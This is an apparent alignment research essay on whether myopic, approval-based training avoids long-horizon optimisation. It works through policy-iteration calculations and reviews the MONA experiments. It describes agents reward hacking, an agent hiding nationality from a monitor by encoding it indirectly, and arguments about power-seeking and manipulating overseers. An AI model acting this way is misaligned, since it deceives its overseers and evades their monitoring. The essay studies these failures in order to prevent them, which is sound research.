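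The discount factor is just as arbitrary. Applied to the overseer's original ratings with γ = 0.5, the formula gives a reward of 4 for maintaining sound track and 3.5 for skipping maintenance, so maintenance has the higher reward even in the first year. With γ = 0, the reward equals the approval. The same four ratings are therefore compatible with any horizon, and algebra can't show whether the overseer is acting as a critic. As Turner says, an argument about maximizing approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer decides what to approve.

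He adds that Ngo's formula relies on rewards for actions, and that rewards for resulting states alone can't reproduce every approval function. For example, an overseer may want the operator to ask permission before repairing the track. A reward based only on the track's condition can't represent that preference, because the track ends up the same either way. Turner summarizes that most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, and every policy is optimal for some reward function, yet most policies do not seek power.

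This is a good objection to using the equivalence as an argument for danger. It doesn't refute Ngo's other premise, because random ratings would never produce a competent transit operator. If the ratings are good enough to train one, something in the overseer's method must track long-run results, and that is the source of the long horizon.

### One mistaken rating or one mistaken value

The equivalence also doesn't guarantee that mistakes have the same results, and mistakes were Shah's main reason for preferring approval. The transit line example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the overseer overrates running on worn track, giving it 6 instead of 2. A myopic agent on worn track will now leave it unrepaired. On sound track, the agent still compares 8 with 6 and does the maintenance, so it never seeks out the overrated state.

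Adding the same 4 points to the reward raises it from −2.5 to 1.5 for each year on worn track, so staying on worn track is worth 15 over the whole future. Skipping maintenance on sound track is also worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15. That is more than any plan that includes maintenance, so an agent trained on this reward lets the track wear out on purpose.

Shah's argument works in this example because the overseer misjudged one rating and left the others alone. An overseer who sincerely believes that each year on worn track is worth 4 points more than it is, and forecasts consistently from that belief, will get every rating wrong:

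| State and action | Correct approval | One rating wrong | Consistent forecast from the mistaken value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound track, maintain | 8 | 8 | 14.3 |
| Sound track, skip maintenance | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Worn track, repair | 5 | 5 | 11.3 |
| Worn track, keep running | 2 | 6 | 15 |

A myopic agent trained on the last column skips maintenance and then runs on worn track forever, just like the agent with the mistaken reward. Ngo made this point when he told Shah that what matters is an error in the process that generates approval, regardless of how many states it affects. A careful, consistent overseer is more exposed to this failure than a sloppy one, because it carries the same mistake from one state to the next. This is awkward for amplification, which aims to make the overseer more careful and consistent.

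### From collecting berries to gaining power

Ngo disputed Shah's claim that approval, unlike most simple rewards, rarely encourages convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. He gave the example of an agent that collects berries. Rewarding the agent for each berry encourages many of these subgoals. If the overseer instead approves of actions to the extent that it expects them to lead to more berries, the agent learns the same subgoals, provided the overseer's predictions are right.

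Suppose the agent can pick 10 berries a day in its own field, or spend one day gaining control of a larger field and then pick 30 a day. Over ten days, staying in its own field yields 100 berries and taking the larger one yields 270. An overseer who rates actions by expected berries will approve of taking the larger field, even though doing so yields no berries that day. If the overseer counts only berries, blocking access to the off switch may also earn a high rating.

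Ngo expected Shah to say that such an approval function isn't simple, because it needs predictions about the distant effects of actions. He answered that every approval function capable of training a competent agent needs such predictions. Most approval functions may well be safe, but that doesn't help developers if none of the safe ones produce the behaviour they want.

He later gave Turner the general version of the argument. To be competitive, a myopic agent needs an overseer who approves of actions because they help reach valuable states. Power helps an agent reach such states, and a competent overseer will predict this. The overseer will therefore approve of actions that gain power, and the agent will learn to take them.

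Shah replied to the berry example that an overseer who sees the agent trying to take over the world will disapprove, and the agent will stop. He guessed that Ngo would say the same of an overseer who gives rewards, and Ngo did, writing that a reward function can penalise unauthorised gains in power just as well, given an equal ability to notice them. Turner called this the likely crux of their disagreement but had no time to reply.

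Two overseers with an "equal ability to notice" harmful plans can still reinforce different behaviour. Suppose neither recognises a harmful plan made of several innocent-looking steps. An overseer who rewards results will reinforce every step when the good-looking result arrives, while one who gives approval in advance will reinforce a step only if it looks worthwhile for reasons the overseer already understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method meant to prevent such multi-step reward hacking. Ngo partly answers the argument that the overseers differ with his example of an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, where the overseer has to predict later paragraphs and can be swayed by them.

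The berry argument shows that approval from a far-sighted overseer can produce far-sighted behaviour, including the accumulation of resources. Some of that behaviour would be welcome, such as a city's transit planner reserving land for a future station. But the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to gain power that its overseer would object to, unless the overseer's forecasts leave out the harm such power could do.

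### Whether separate approvals add up to a dangerous plan

Turner compared two ways of getting an AI to give him a fun day. One trains it to maximize an imperfectly defined reward for his having a fun day. He expects the best policy for that reward to take over the world and not give him much fun. The other rates each action by whether he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. The AI would still have some instrumental aims, since he wouldn't approve of actions that break it. But the best policy would be dangerous only if many approvals, each predicted more or less independently, all favoured the steps of a dangerous plan.

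If the approvals were independent, this would be strong protection. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps and the overseer has an even chance of wrongly approving each. The chance of approving all 20 is about one in a million. But if one mistaken belief would lead the overseer to approve every step, and the overseer has a 10% chance of holding it, that chance rises to one in ten.

Ngo denied that the approvals are independent, because Turner would judge every action by the same standard, whether it leads to a fun adventure. He seems right, and amplification makes the dependence stronger, because the overseer gets advice from copies of one model. But dependence can also prevent a takeover, because an overseer who worries about losing control will apply that worry to all 20 steps and reject the first one. Ngo's conclusion follows only if the overseer's judgments share a particular mistake, which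 is to count what extra power makes possible and neglect what it puts at risk.

Turner also asked why a search for high approval should lead to power-seeking, since an agent can have reason to manipulate people even if it doesn't seek power. He thought an agent that maximized the approval people would really give might only manipulate its overseer in the short term. Another commenter thought it depended on the strength of the search. If an agent could examine every possible action, and a terrible one would get the highest approval, it might choose something like taking over the world. The commenter thought a more realistic agent would manipulate only Turner and his immediate surroundings.

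Turner's mathematical results fit this view fairly well. They give conditions under which optimal policies tend to seek power when nothing favours one reward function over another, and the tendency generally grows as the discount factor approaches 1. An overseer's approvals are not a random draw from all possible reward functions, and their discount factor is 0. However, the results are about optimal policies. Turner thought it plausible that almost any useful training signal leads real agents to learn instrumental goals, but he was unsure whether that includes myopic training. He also realised during the exchange that he had been thinking about how an agent reasons, while Ngo was talking about how developers train it.

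### Imitating a far-sighted optimizer

Hubinger disputed Ngo's starting point, arguing that a myopic agent can do well on long tasks by trying to be as close to HCH as possible, an aim defined without reference to long-term consequences. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that calling such an agent "myopic" makes the word nearly useless as a description. Suppose one system uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q* from experience, and developers train a second system with γ = 0 to imitate it. Demski saw no significant difference between the two. If the Q-learner maintains the track because worn track costs more later, the imitator maintains it too.

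Demski argued that whether the training code adds up later rewards is a superficial feature, because developers can move the long-range calculation out of the agent and into whatever supplies its training signal. He took this to be the main point of Ngo's critique and the part he agreed with.

Demski also saw some merit in Shah's defence. A berry collector trained on approval gets no credit for building infrastructure that will later help it fool its judge. An agent trained to maximize its total approval over time could benefit greatly from that infrastructure. A third agent, trained myopically to imitate the second, would build it too, despite having γ = 0. Demski therefore wanted a definition of myopic training under which small errors in the training signal rarely cause huge errors in outcomes, but he admitted that he didn't know how to write one.

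Hubinger accepted that the two training setups are equivalent, but not that the resulting models must be the same internally. A model that imitates the Q-learner will copy its odd habits, while a model that directly optimizes the reward will not. For example, if a Q-learner that schedules trains has picked up the habit of sending out an empty one at noon, the imitator will send it too, but the optimizer will cancel it to save fuel.

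The example is trivial, but the distinction may matter for HCH. Some human scruples look like odd habits if you consider only the person's goal. A planner might refuse to mislead residents about a new line even when misleading them would get it built sooner. A faithful imitator would also refuse, whereas a model that had learned only the planner's goal might not. Shah replied that he, Demski and Ngo all agreed that this kind of imitation inside the model would be beneficial, but doubted that myopic training would produce it.

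Part of the trouble was that the participants meant different things by "myopic". Ngo meant training with γ = 0. Hubinger sometimes meant that no human evaluates the model's output. Shah brought up two imitation algorithms, GAIL and AIRL, that he would not call myopic. Hubinger would call them myopic because they learn only from recordings of an expert's behaviour, not from the expert's evaluations.

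Hubinger's usage reflects a limit on the claim that the overseer is a critic. Ngo's definition of approval includes imitation, where the rating measures how close the agent's action is to the overseer's own choice. If the overseer would maintain the track, maintaining it might score 0 and any other action −1. The formula still converts these scores into an equivalent reward, but they don't rank actions by long-run value, and even an action better than the overseer's choice gets −1. In imitative amplification, the overseer supplies the behaviour to copy, and any estimate of long-run value is part of how the overseer chooses that behaviour.

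The loop could still amount to policy iteration, as in the shortest-path puzzle, if the human asks copies of the model what will happen to the track under the current way of running the line and then recommends a better one.

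## How repeated one-step improvement can lengthen the horizon: a worked calculation

Whether repeating the loop adds foresight depends on what the overseer's ratings take into account. The small invented example below illustrates standard theory and shows exactly how this works. Nobody has run it as an experiment.

A city builds a railway in five stages, numbered 0 to 4. At each stage it can stop or continue. Stopping ends the project. It gives a reward of 1 at stages 0 to 3, because the city can run buses along the cleared route, and a reward of 10 at stage 4, when the line is complete. Continuing gives no immediate reward and leads to the next stage, except at stage 4, where there is no next stage and the city ends up with nothing. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The first model imitates planners who always stop.

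### One stage further back each round

Policy iteration begins by evaluating the planners' policy, which is worth 1 at stages 0 to 3 and 10 at stage 4. The improvement step then compares stopping with continuing once and following the planners' policy afterwards. At stage 3, continuing completes the line and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the new policy continues there. At stage 2, continuing is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the planners stop at stage 3. Stopping at once is worth 1, so the new policy still stops at stage 2 and, for the same reason, at stages 0 and 1.

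In round two the evaluation covers the new policy. Stage 3 is now worth 9, so continuing from stage 2 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and stage 2 changes too. Each further round carries the payoff back one more stage:

| Value of the policy at | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (planners) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
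| After round 3 | 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After round 4 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A fifth round changes nothing, because the policy is now optimal. Every comparison was between two actions at one stage, and nobody drew up a four-stage plan. Yet a model trained on the results with γ = 0 would learn to give up a guaranteed payoff four times in a row to complete the line. Testing the model only from stage 0 would have shown no change for three rounds and then a jump from 1 to 6.56 in the fourth.

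*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same chain, with a reward only at the far end and a starting policy that always exits. Policy iteration corrects one state per round, so a chain of n steps takes about n rounds. If the improvement step looks h steps ahead instead of one, the chain takes about n/h rounds. In the railway example, two-step lookahead corrects stages 3 and 2 in the first round and stages 1 and 0 in the second.

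The general guarantee is weaker than the chain suggests. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves that each round with h-step lookahead shrinks the largest gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to at most γ^h times its previous size. With one-step lookahead on the railway, that gap goes from 8 to 7.1, 6.29, 5.56 and then 0.

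More rounds bring the policy's horizon closer to the limit set by the discount implicit in the overseer's judgments, but not past it. On a longer railway with the same payoffs, the advantage of continuing would spread back 21 stages and no further, since 0.9²¹ × 10 is about 1.09 and 0.9²² × 10 is about 0.98.

### Three overseers on the same railway

The calculation assumed that someone re-evaluates the current policy in every round. Suppose instead that the overseer's approval stays fixed at the planners' Q-values, so that continuing earns 9 at stage 3 and 0.9 at stages 0 to 2 in every round. The model learns to continue at stage 3 in round one, but further rounds change nothing, and the policy is still worth 1 from stage 0.

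The table above shows the result if the overseer re-estimates approval for the current model. If the overseer can already see the whole chain, approval for continuing is 6.56 at stage 0, so exact distillation produces the far-sighted policy in a single round. The model then has the same horizon as the overseer, and later rounds don't lengthen it. Efroni and colleagues similarly note that one iteration is enough in the limit as h grows without bound.

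Each of these has a recognisable counterpart in an amplification scheme.

- Frozen approval corresponds to developers who collect human ratings once, train a reward model on them, and use it in every later round. The raters judged each action by where it would lead if people carried on as they did at the time, and nobody has asked them again since.
- Re-estimated approval corresponds to a human H who asks copies of the current model M what they would do at the next stage, and rates the present action by the answer.
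- Inherited foresight corresponds to an H who works out the thirty-year plan, alone or with helpers, before M learns anything from H's answers.

Re-estimation is the case that matters most for the dispute, and it can easily happen by accident. H's assistants in amplification are copies of the latest M, so a forecast that relies on them is automatically a forecast of how the latest M would behave. H can ask the same question and apply the same standards in every round, and the ratings will still become more far-sighted. Each rating is a human judgment, as the defenders say, but in this case that judgment doesn't fix the horizon. If H instead rates "continue" by whether it breaks a promise to residents, or by its cost this year, the loop has no forecast to update.

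In *Dual Policy Iteration*, Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018) analyse the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration. In both, the planner searches to a fixed depth and then adds the estimated value of following the current fast policy from there. They say this added value ensures that the planner outperforms the fast policy. It also makes the planner's estimate change with the policy from round to round. When an optimal expert is available during training, the same framework reduces to an existing imitation-learning method, which is the inherited case.

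*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, a 2026 robotics paper, reports that two rounds of distillation raised the success rate of the policy alone from 13.3% to 20.0% and then to 46.7%. The researchers also tested the value function separately by keeping the first-round policy fixed and changing only the value function that guided it. The policy succeeded 40.0% of the time with the first-round value function and 66.7% with the second-round one. So re-estimating the value function can improve results substantially without any change in the policy. Some of that gain may come from greater accuracy rather than a longer horizon, and the robotics task, unlike the overseer's, has a definite outcome to learn from.

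Frozen approval isn't always short-sighted, though. If the planners had flipped a coin at every stage to decide whether to continue, their Q-values would reflect the times they reached the end. Continuing would then be worth 4.5 at stage 3, 2.48 at stage 2, 1.56 at stage 1 and 1.15 at stage 0, against 1 for stopping, so one round on these frozen ratings would give the optimal policy.

This happens surprisingly often in practice. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a measure of how far ahead an algorithm has to look before it can act greedily on the Q-values of a random policy. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), tested standard environments with some randomness added. In more than half, a single greedy step on the random policy's Q-values achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.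 Many of the others needed only two to five steps of calculation first. So although refusing to update the ratings guarantees that the horizon stops growing after one round, that round may already have been enough.

### Stronger selection without a longer horizon

Repetition also strengthens selection, which is easy to confuse with a longer horizon. Suppose M writes four answers, and developers pick the one that scores highest under a fixed scoring rule and train M to reproduce that choice. They then repeat the process with the new M.

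An answer's rank is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. The best of four independent answers has a rank of at most u only if all four do, which has probability u⁴. After a second round the probability is (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶, the same as for the best of 16 answers from the original model. In general, k rounds of best-of-n amount to one round of best-of-nᵏ, so five rounds of best-of-four equal a single choice among 4⁵ = 1,024 answers. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this rule to train language models toward a large n with less computation, by repeatedly distilling the best of a small number of samples.

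The shift away from the original model is also simple to calculate. The best of N answers has the density N·u^(N−1), and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

That is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 4 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. These results assume that every distillation is exact and that no two answers tie. The divergence formula also assumes there are so many possible answers that M almost never writes the same one twice.

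None of this changes what the score measures. On the railway, suppose the planners continue by accident 1% of the time, and the score stays fixed at the planners' Q-values. At stage 3, where continuing scores higher, five rounds of best-of-four selection raise its frequency to 3.9%, 15%, 47%, 92% and then 99.997%. At stages 0 to 2, continuing scores lower, so selection nearly eliminates it. Five rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 samples, yet the model still continues only when the payoff is at most one stage away.

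If the scores had been re-estimated, the first round would have been enough to change stage 2. Once the model continues 3.9% of the time at stage 3, that stage is worth about 1.32, and continuing from stage 2 is worth 1.18. Many practical systems combine both effects. For example, in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), a robot controller simulates 100 candidate actions for 20 time steps each and adds a value network's estimate of what follows. Training then updates both the policy and the value network before the next round.

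Optimising against a fixed score can still do harm. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually over-optimises the reward model, and repetition reaches a large N quickly. But exploiting a flaw in how an overseer reads a single answer is a different problem from planning ahead, and developers would look for the two in different places.

### The critic that any two policies imply

The implicit critic, the value estimate that no component states, has an exact form. Suppose the new policy reweights the old one according to

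πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp(Aₖ(s, a)/β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", β sets how small the change is, and A is the advantage, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Taking logarithms gives

β · log[πₖ₊₁(a | s)/πₖ(a | s)] = Aₖ(s, a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in the state. So an observer who has only the two policies can recover the advantage, up to the scale β and one constant per state. The left-hand side is the implicit critic.

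In some algorithms it is a real long-horizon critic. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, study a standard reinforcement learning method that adds a multiple of the current policy's Q-function to the policy's log-probabilities in each round. They prove that these updates, which can look like a series of small adjustments, are exactly policy iteration with two kinds of smoothing. The improvement step uses a weighted average of all past Q-functions, and it shifts probability toward the better actions without switching to them entirely. The policy still converges to the optimum over the whole future.

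However, the formula works for any two policies that give every action some probability. Suppose M continues 10% of the time at some stage before a round and 50% after it. With β = 1, the implicit critic rates continuing 2.2 points above stopping. That difference may reflect a payoff four stages away or just the overseer's preference for the word "continue". With β = 4, the same change implies a difference of 8.8 points, and an observer can't determine from the two policies which β is right.

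Sessa and colleagues show, for example, that best-of-n produces the optimal policy for a certain reward combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model. When ties are negligible, that reward is the logarithm of u, the answer's rank among the original model's answers. The implicit critic here is just the ranking by the fixed score, so if the score counts only this year's construction bill, the critic does too. Turner found the same weakness in Ngo's conversion of approvals into rewards.

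The implicit critic's response to changes in later behaviour would be better evidence of a long horizon. With β known, its preference for continuing over stopping at stage 2 is −0.1 in every round under frozen approval. Under re-estimated approval, it is −0.1 in the first round and 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 in the second, because the model has changed what it does at stage 3. An overseer who sees the whole chain gives 7.1 in both rounds. Researchers could test a real overseer by keeping the present decision the same, swapping in a model that behaves differently later, and checking whether the ratings change. Changing the behaviour at more and more distant stages would show how long the horizon is.

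### What imperfect steps do to the horizon

Real overseers misjudge and real models imitate badly. Approximate policy iteration is the theory of what happens when the evaluation or improvement step contains errors. The classic result, which *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) takes as its starting point, is that errors of at most ε per round can eventually cost the policy up to

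2γε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the optimum. For γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, and for γ = 0.99 it is 19,800. An error of 0.05 per round could thus cost as much as 9, nearly the whole value of the railway. That is the worst case, and the paper says researchers commonly consider it too pessimistic for practical use. The railway is far more forgiving. Once the payoff has reached a stage, continuing there beats stopping by at least 5.56, so an error of 0.05 makes no difference.

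Conservative policy iteration mixes only a little of the improved policy into the old one in each round. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, shows that its guarantee can be arbitrarily better than ordinary policy iteration's, but the number of rounds grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds instead of about 5, ignoring other constants. Sun and colleagues find something similar for a fast policy that imitates a planner. The guaranteed improvement per round includes the planner's advantage over the fast policy, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the imitation step and with 1/(1 − γ)².

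This kind of caution slows the growth of the horizon but doesn't prevent it. If each round on the railway mixes in 10% of the improved policy, the model first continues at stage 3 in round one, at stage 2 in round two, at stage 1 in round three and at stage 0 in round six. With the exact method, it continued at stage 0 by round four. The change is also gradual, since the model continues from stage 0 only 10% of the time in round six, so anyone watching has some warning.

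Imperfect imitation shortens the horizon. Suppose that wherever the improved policy continues, the distilled model still stops one time in ten. The model is then less likely to complete a long wait, and an overseer who forecasts correctly takes this into account. On the long railway, the advantage of continuing spreads back 14 stages instead of 21.

A mistake that the overseer repeats in every round has the opposite effect. Suppose the complete line is worth 1, but the overseer believes it is worth 10. After round one, this misleads the model only at stage 3. By round four, the model continues from stage 0 to the end and gets 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66 instead of the 1 it could have had by stopping. Under frozen approval, the mistake would still have affected only stage 3, where the model gets 0.9 instead of 1.

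*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in simulated robots trained on fixed sets of recorded behaviour. It compares one improvement step on the Q-function of the recorded behaviour with repeated steps, each using a new estimate for the latest policy. On medium-quality recordings of a running robot, one step scored 55.6, several steps 40.8, and continual updating 47.4. The paper's explanation, which it calls iterative error exploitation, is that errors in the Q-function act like an extra reward. When the same data produce every estimate, the errors persist, and each new policy gets better at collecting that extra reward over the long run. Repetition helped when the recordings came from random behaviour, where one step scored 6.9 and continual updating 16.3.

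Amplification can have the same problem when H and the copies of M share a mistake, such as the planners' overestimate of ridership. Fresh evidence in each round would help, for the same reason that fresh data help the robots.

Distillation can make the model worse even when the amplified system is better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this for a family of training objectives that includes those of some current self-distillation methods. Suppose a plan can be excellent (worth 1), mediocre (0.5) or bad (0), and M proposes these 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average of 0.40. The amplified system proposes them 50%, 1% and 49% of the time, for an average of 0.505. One common objective, reverse KL, mainly penalises M for proposing too many mediocre plans. Moving M a tenth of the way toward the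 amplified system, measured in log-probabilities, leaves it with 14% excellent, 48% mediocre and 38% bad plans, and its average falls to 0.38. Ordinary imitation by cross-entropy avoids this, since moving M a tenth of the way in plain probabilities raises its average to about 0.41.

The same researchers identify another way distillation can affect the horizon. If training scores M's imitation over a whole sequence of actions, the full gradient includes a term that rewards an early action for leading to situations where M will later match its teacher. Methods that drop this term train each step only on its own mismatch. In a two-step example that Agrawal and colleagues construct, these methods settle at a reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. An imitation objective is therefore myopic only if developers leave later mismatches out of it, which can reduce performance.

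## Whether approval depends on what actions actually lead to

In the railway example, repetition lengthened the horizon only when the overseer's ratings changed with the model's later behaviour. An overseer can track that behaviour by predicting it or by watching what happens, and much of the dispute between Ngo and Shah depends on how different these two methods are. The most direct experiments on the question are in the MONA paper, which Shah and several colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025.

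### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step if at least two of its steps are jointly necessary for the high return but insufficient individually. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. MONA targets only the multi-step kind. Its training signal for taking action a in state s is

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

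Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Training favours the action with the highest sum of the two at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning would replace rᴬ with the rewards the agent later collects. As with Christiano's Arthur, the future affects a MONA agent's choice only through the overseer's judgement of it.

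Theorem 3.1 of the paper identifies which later states the agent has an incentive to control. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. The agent has an incentive to control some quantity X if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through X, to something the training objective counts. Let s₁ be the state that the action a₁ brings about. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains the path

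a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

and since r₃ counts, the agent has an incentive to control s₁, s₂ and s₃. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for a₁ count, and both depend on s₁ alone. The agent has an incentive to control s₁ and those two rewards, and nothing later.

Suppose a transit agent can buy a delay counter this year that will miss most delays in year three. Under MONA, only this year's approval can reinforce the purchase, not the falsely low delay counts in year three.

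The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram has no arrow from a later state to the approval for a₁. If the overseer waits until year three and then rates the purchase by the reported delays, the diagram gains an arrow from s₃ to that approval. The agent then has an incentive to control s₃ under the same criterion, even with γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval directly, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad purchase is a good one.

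### Coding, loans and a camera

In each of three experiments, the researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. They changed only whether rewards from the end of a task reinforced actions at the beginning.

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told the model it was a "bad programmer" because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. A fixed copy of the same model graded each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test grade counted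 a tenth as much as the program's reward.

The grading did not measure whether the tests covered the problem, so ten copies of one easy, correct test got full marks. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting this. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged, and leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, its programs returned a constant.

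The MONA model kept writing varied tests and working programs. Across ten random seeds, it scored lower on the training reward than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but higher on the researchers' held-out tests. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced the first half of it. MONA's reward didn't favour varied tests either, so the model presumably already tended to write them before this training.

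The loan experiment tested whether an agent would get forbidden information past a monitor. The researchers generated loan applications in which whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised the application, and a frozen copy of the model penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary.

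Over five seeds, both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. MONA made about as many correct decisions as is possible without using nationality, and ordinary reinforcement learning made more. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality in the application, MONA's performance stayed the same, but that of ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, because its agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly through how it presented ordinary facts.

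The monitor mattered less than the experiment's design suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were qualitatively the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties teach an agent to hide things. But this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two training methods, because the hidden use of nationality appeared only when the final decision's reward was used to train the summary.

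The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each move costs 0.01. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the DeepMind team released for agents with neural networks:

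| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from stumbling on it.

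In a version where they could compute the best policy exactly, they varied the optimization horizon, which is the number of later steps that training took into account. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Developers could use this to choose a horizon only if they knew how many steps the hack took, and usually they won't.

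### Hacking returns when approval comes from results

MONA's overseers did not look at what the actions led to. To test whether this mattered, Farquhar and colleagues changed how the loan agent's summaries earned approval. A decision-maker, which training did not update, read each summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The score for that decision became the summary's approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time.

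The agent quickly learned to convey nationality again, and changing the applicant's nationality changed the decisions, as it had under ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the decision-maker stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still learn what influences the frozen decision-maker.

This is strong evidence for part of Ngo's case. A standard way to estimate Qπ is to play out the rest of a task under a fixed policy and record the score. The experiment shows that a language model trained with γ = 0 on such an estimate can learn the same undesired strategy it would have learned from training over the whole task, so the discount factor alone gives little protection.

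If the approval for an action is the value, under an expert's policy π, of the state the action leads to, the MONA agent picks the action with the highest Qπ. Farquhar and colleagues note that this is one step of policy improvement, and they use the policy improvement theorem to prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. They count this as an advantage over imitation, which can only match the expert. Replacing π with the improved policy, re-estimating its value and training again would be ordinary policy iteration.

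If the approval comes from an optimal policy's value function, the MONA agent is optimal too, as in Ngo's argument with Q*. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the flawed reward blocks the camera, so a one-step agent given approval from that policy's value function would block it too. The agent in the experiment behaved well because its approval came from a policy that did not block the camera.

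Repeated rounds could bring back some of the coordination that freezing removes. Suppose the loan agent learns in round one to write summaries that influence the frozen decision-maker through a hidden signal. Developers then train a new decision-maker on those summaries, and it learns to read the signal because this makes its decisions more accurate. If they freeze this new decision-maker and use it to score summaries in round two, a signal that only it can decode will earn approval. Summary-writing and decision-making thus become coordinated over several rounds, even though each round is myopic.

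Nobody has tested this over separate rounds, but Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar within a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared the scores of the agent's decisions with those of a frozen model reading the same summaries. The agent's advantage was small at first, so the early hack worked on almost any reader. The advantage grew during training as the agent became better at decoding its own summaries.

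### Six ways to construct approval

The frozen decision-maker is one point on a scale. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does | The overseer may misjudge it |
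| Delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from whatever the simulator leaves out |
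| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and computes what reinforcement learning would | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right basis for approval in many cases, and say that their main experiments used approval of that kind. But the graders in the language-model experiments made only narrow checks, one for whether tests were correct and the other for references to nationality. Neither tried to forecast how well the task would turn out. The experiments show that a rough standard for each step can be enough for useful work on these tasks. This bears on Ngo's argument that competent agents need an overseer who forecasts, but the experiments don't show what happens when the overseer forecasts well.

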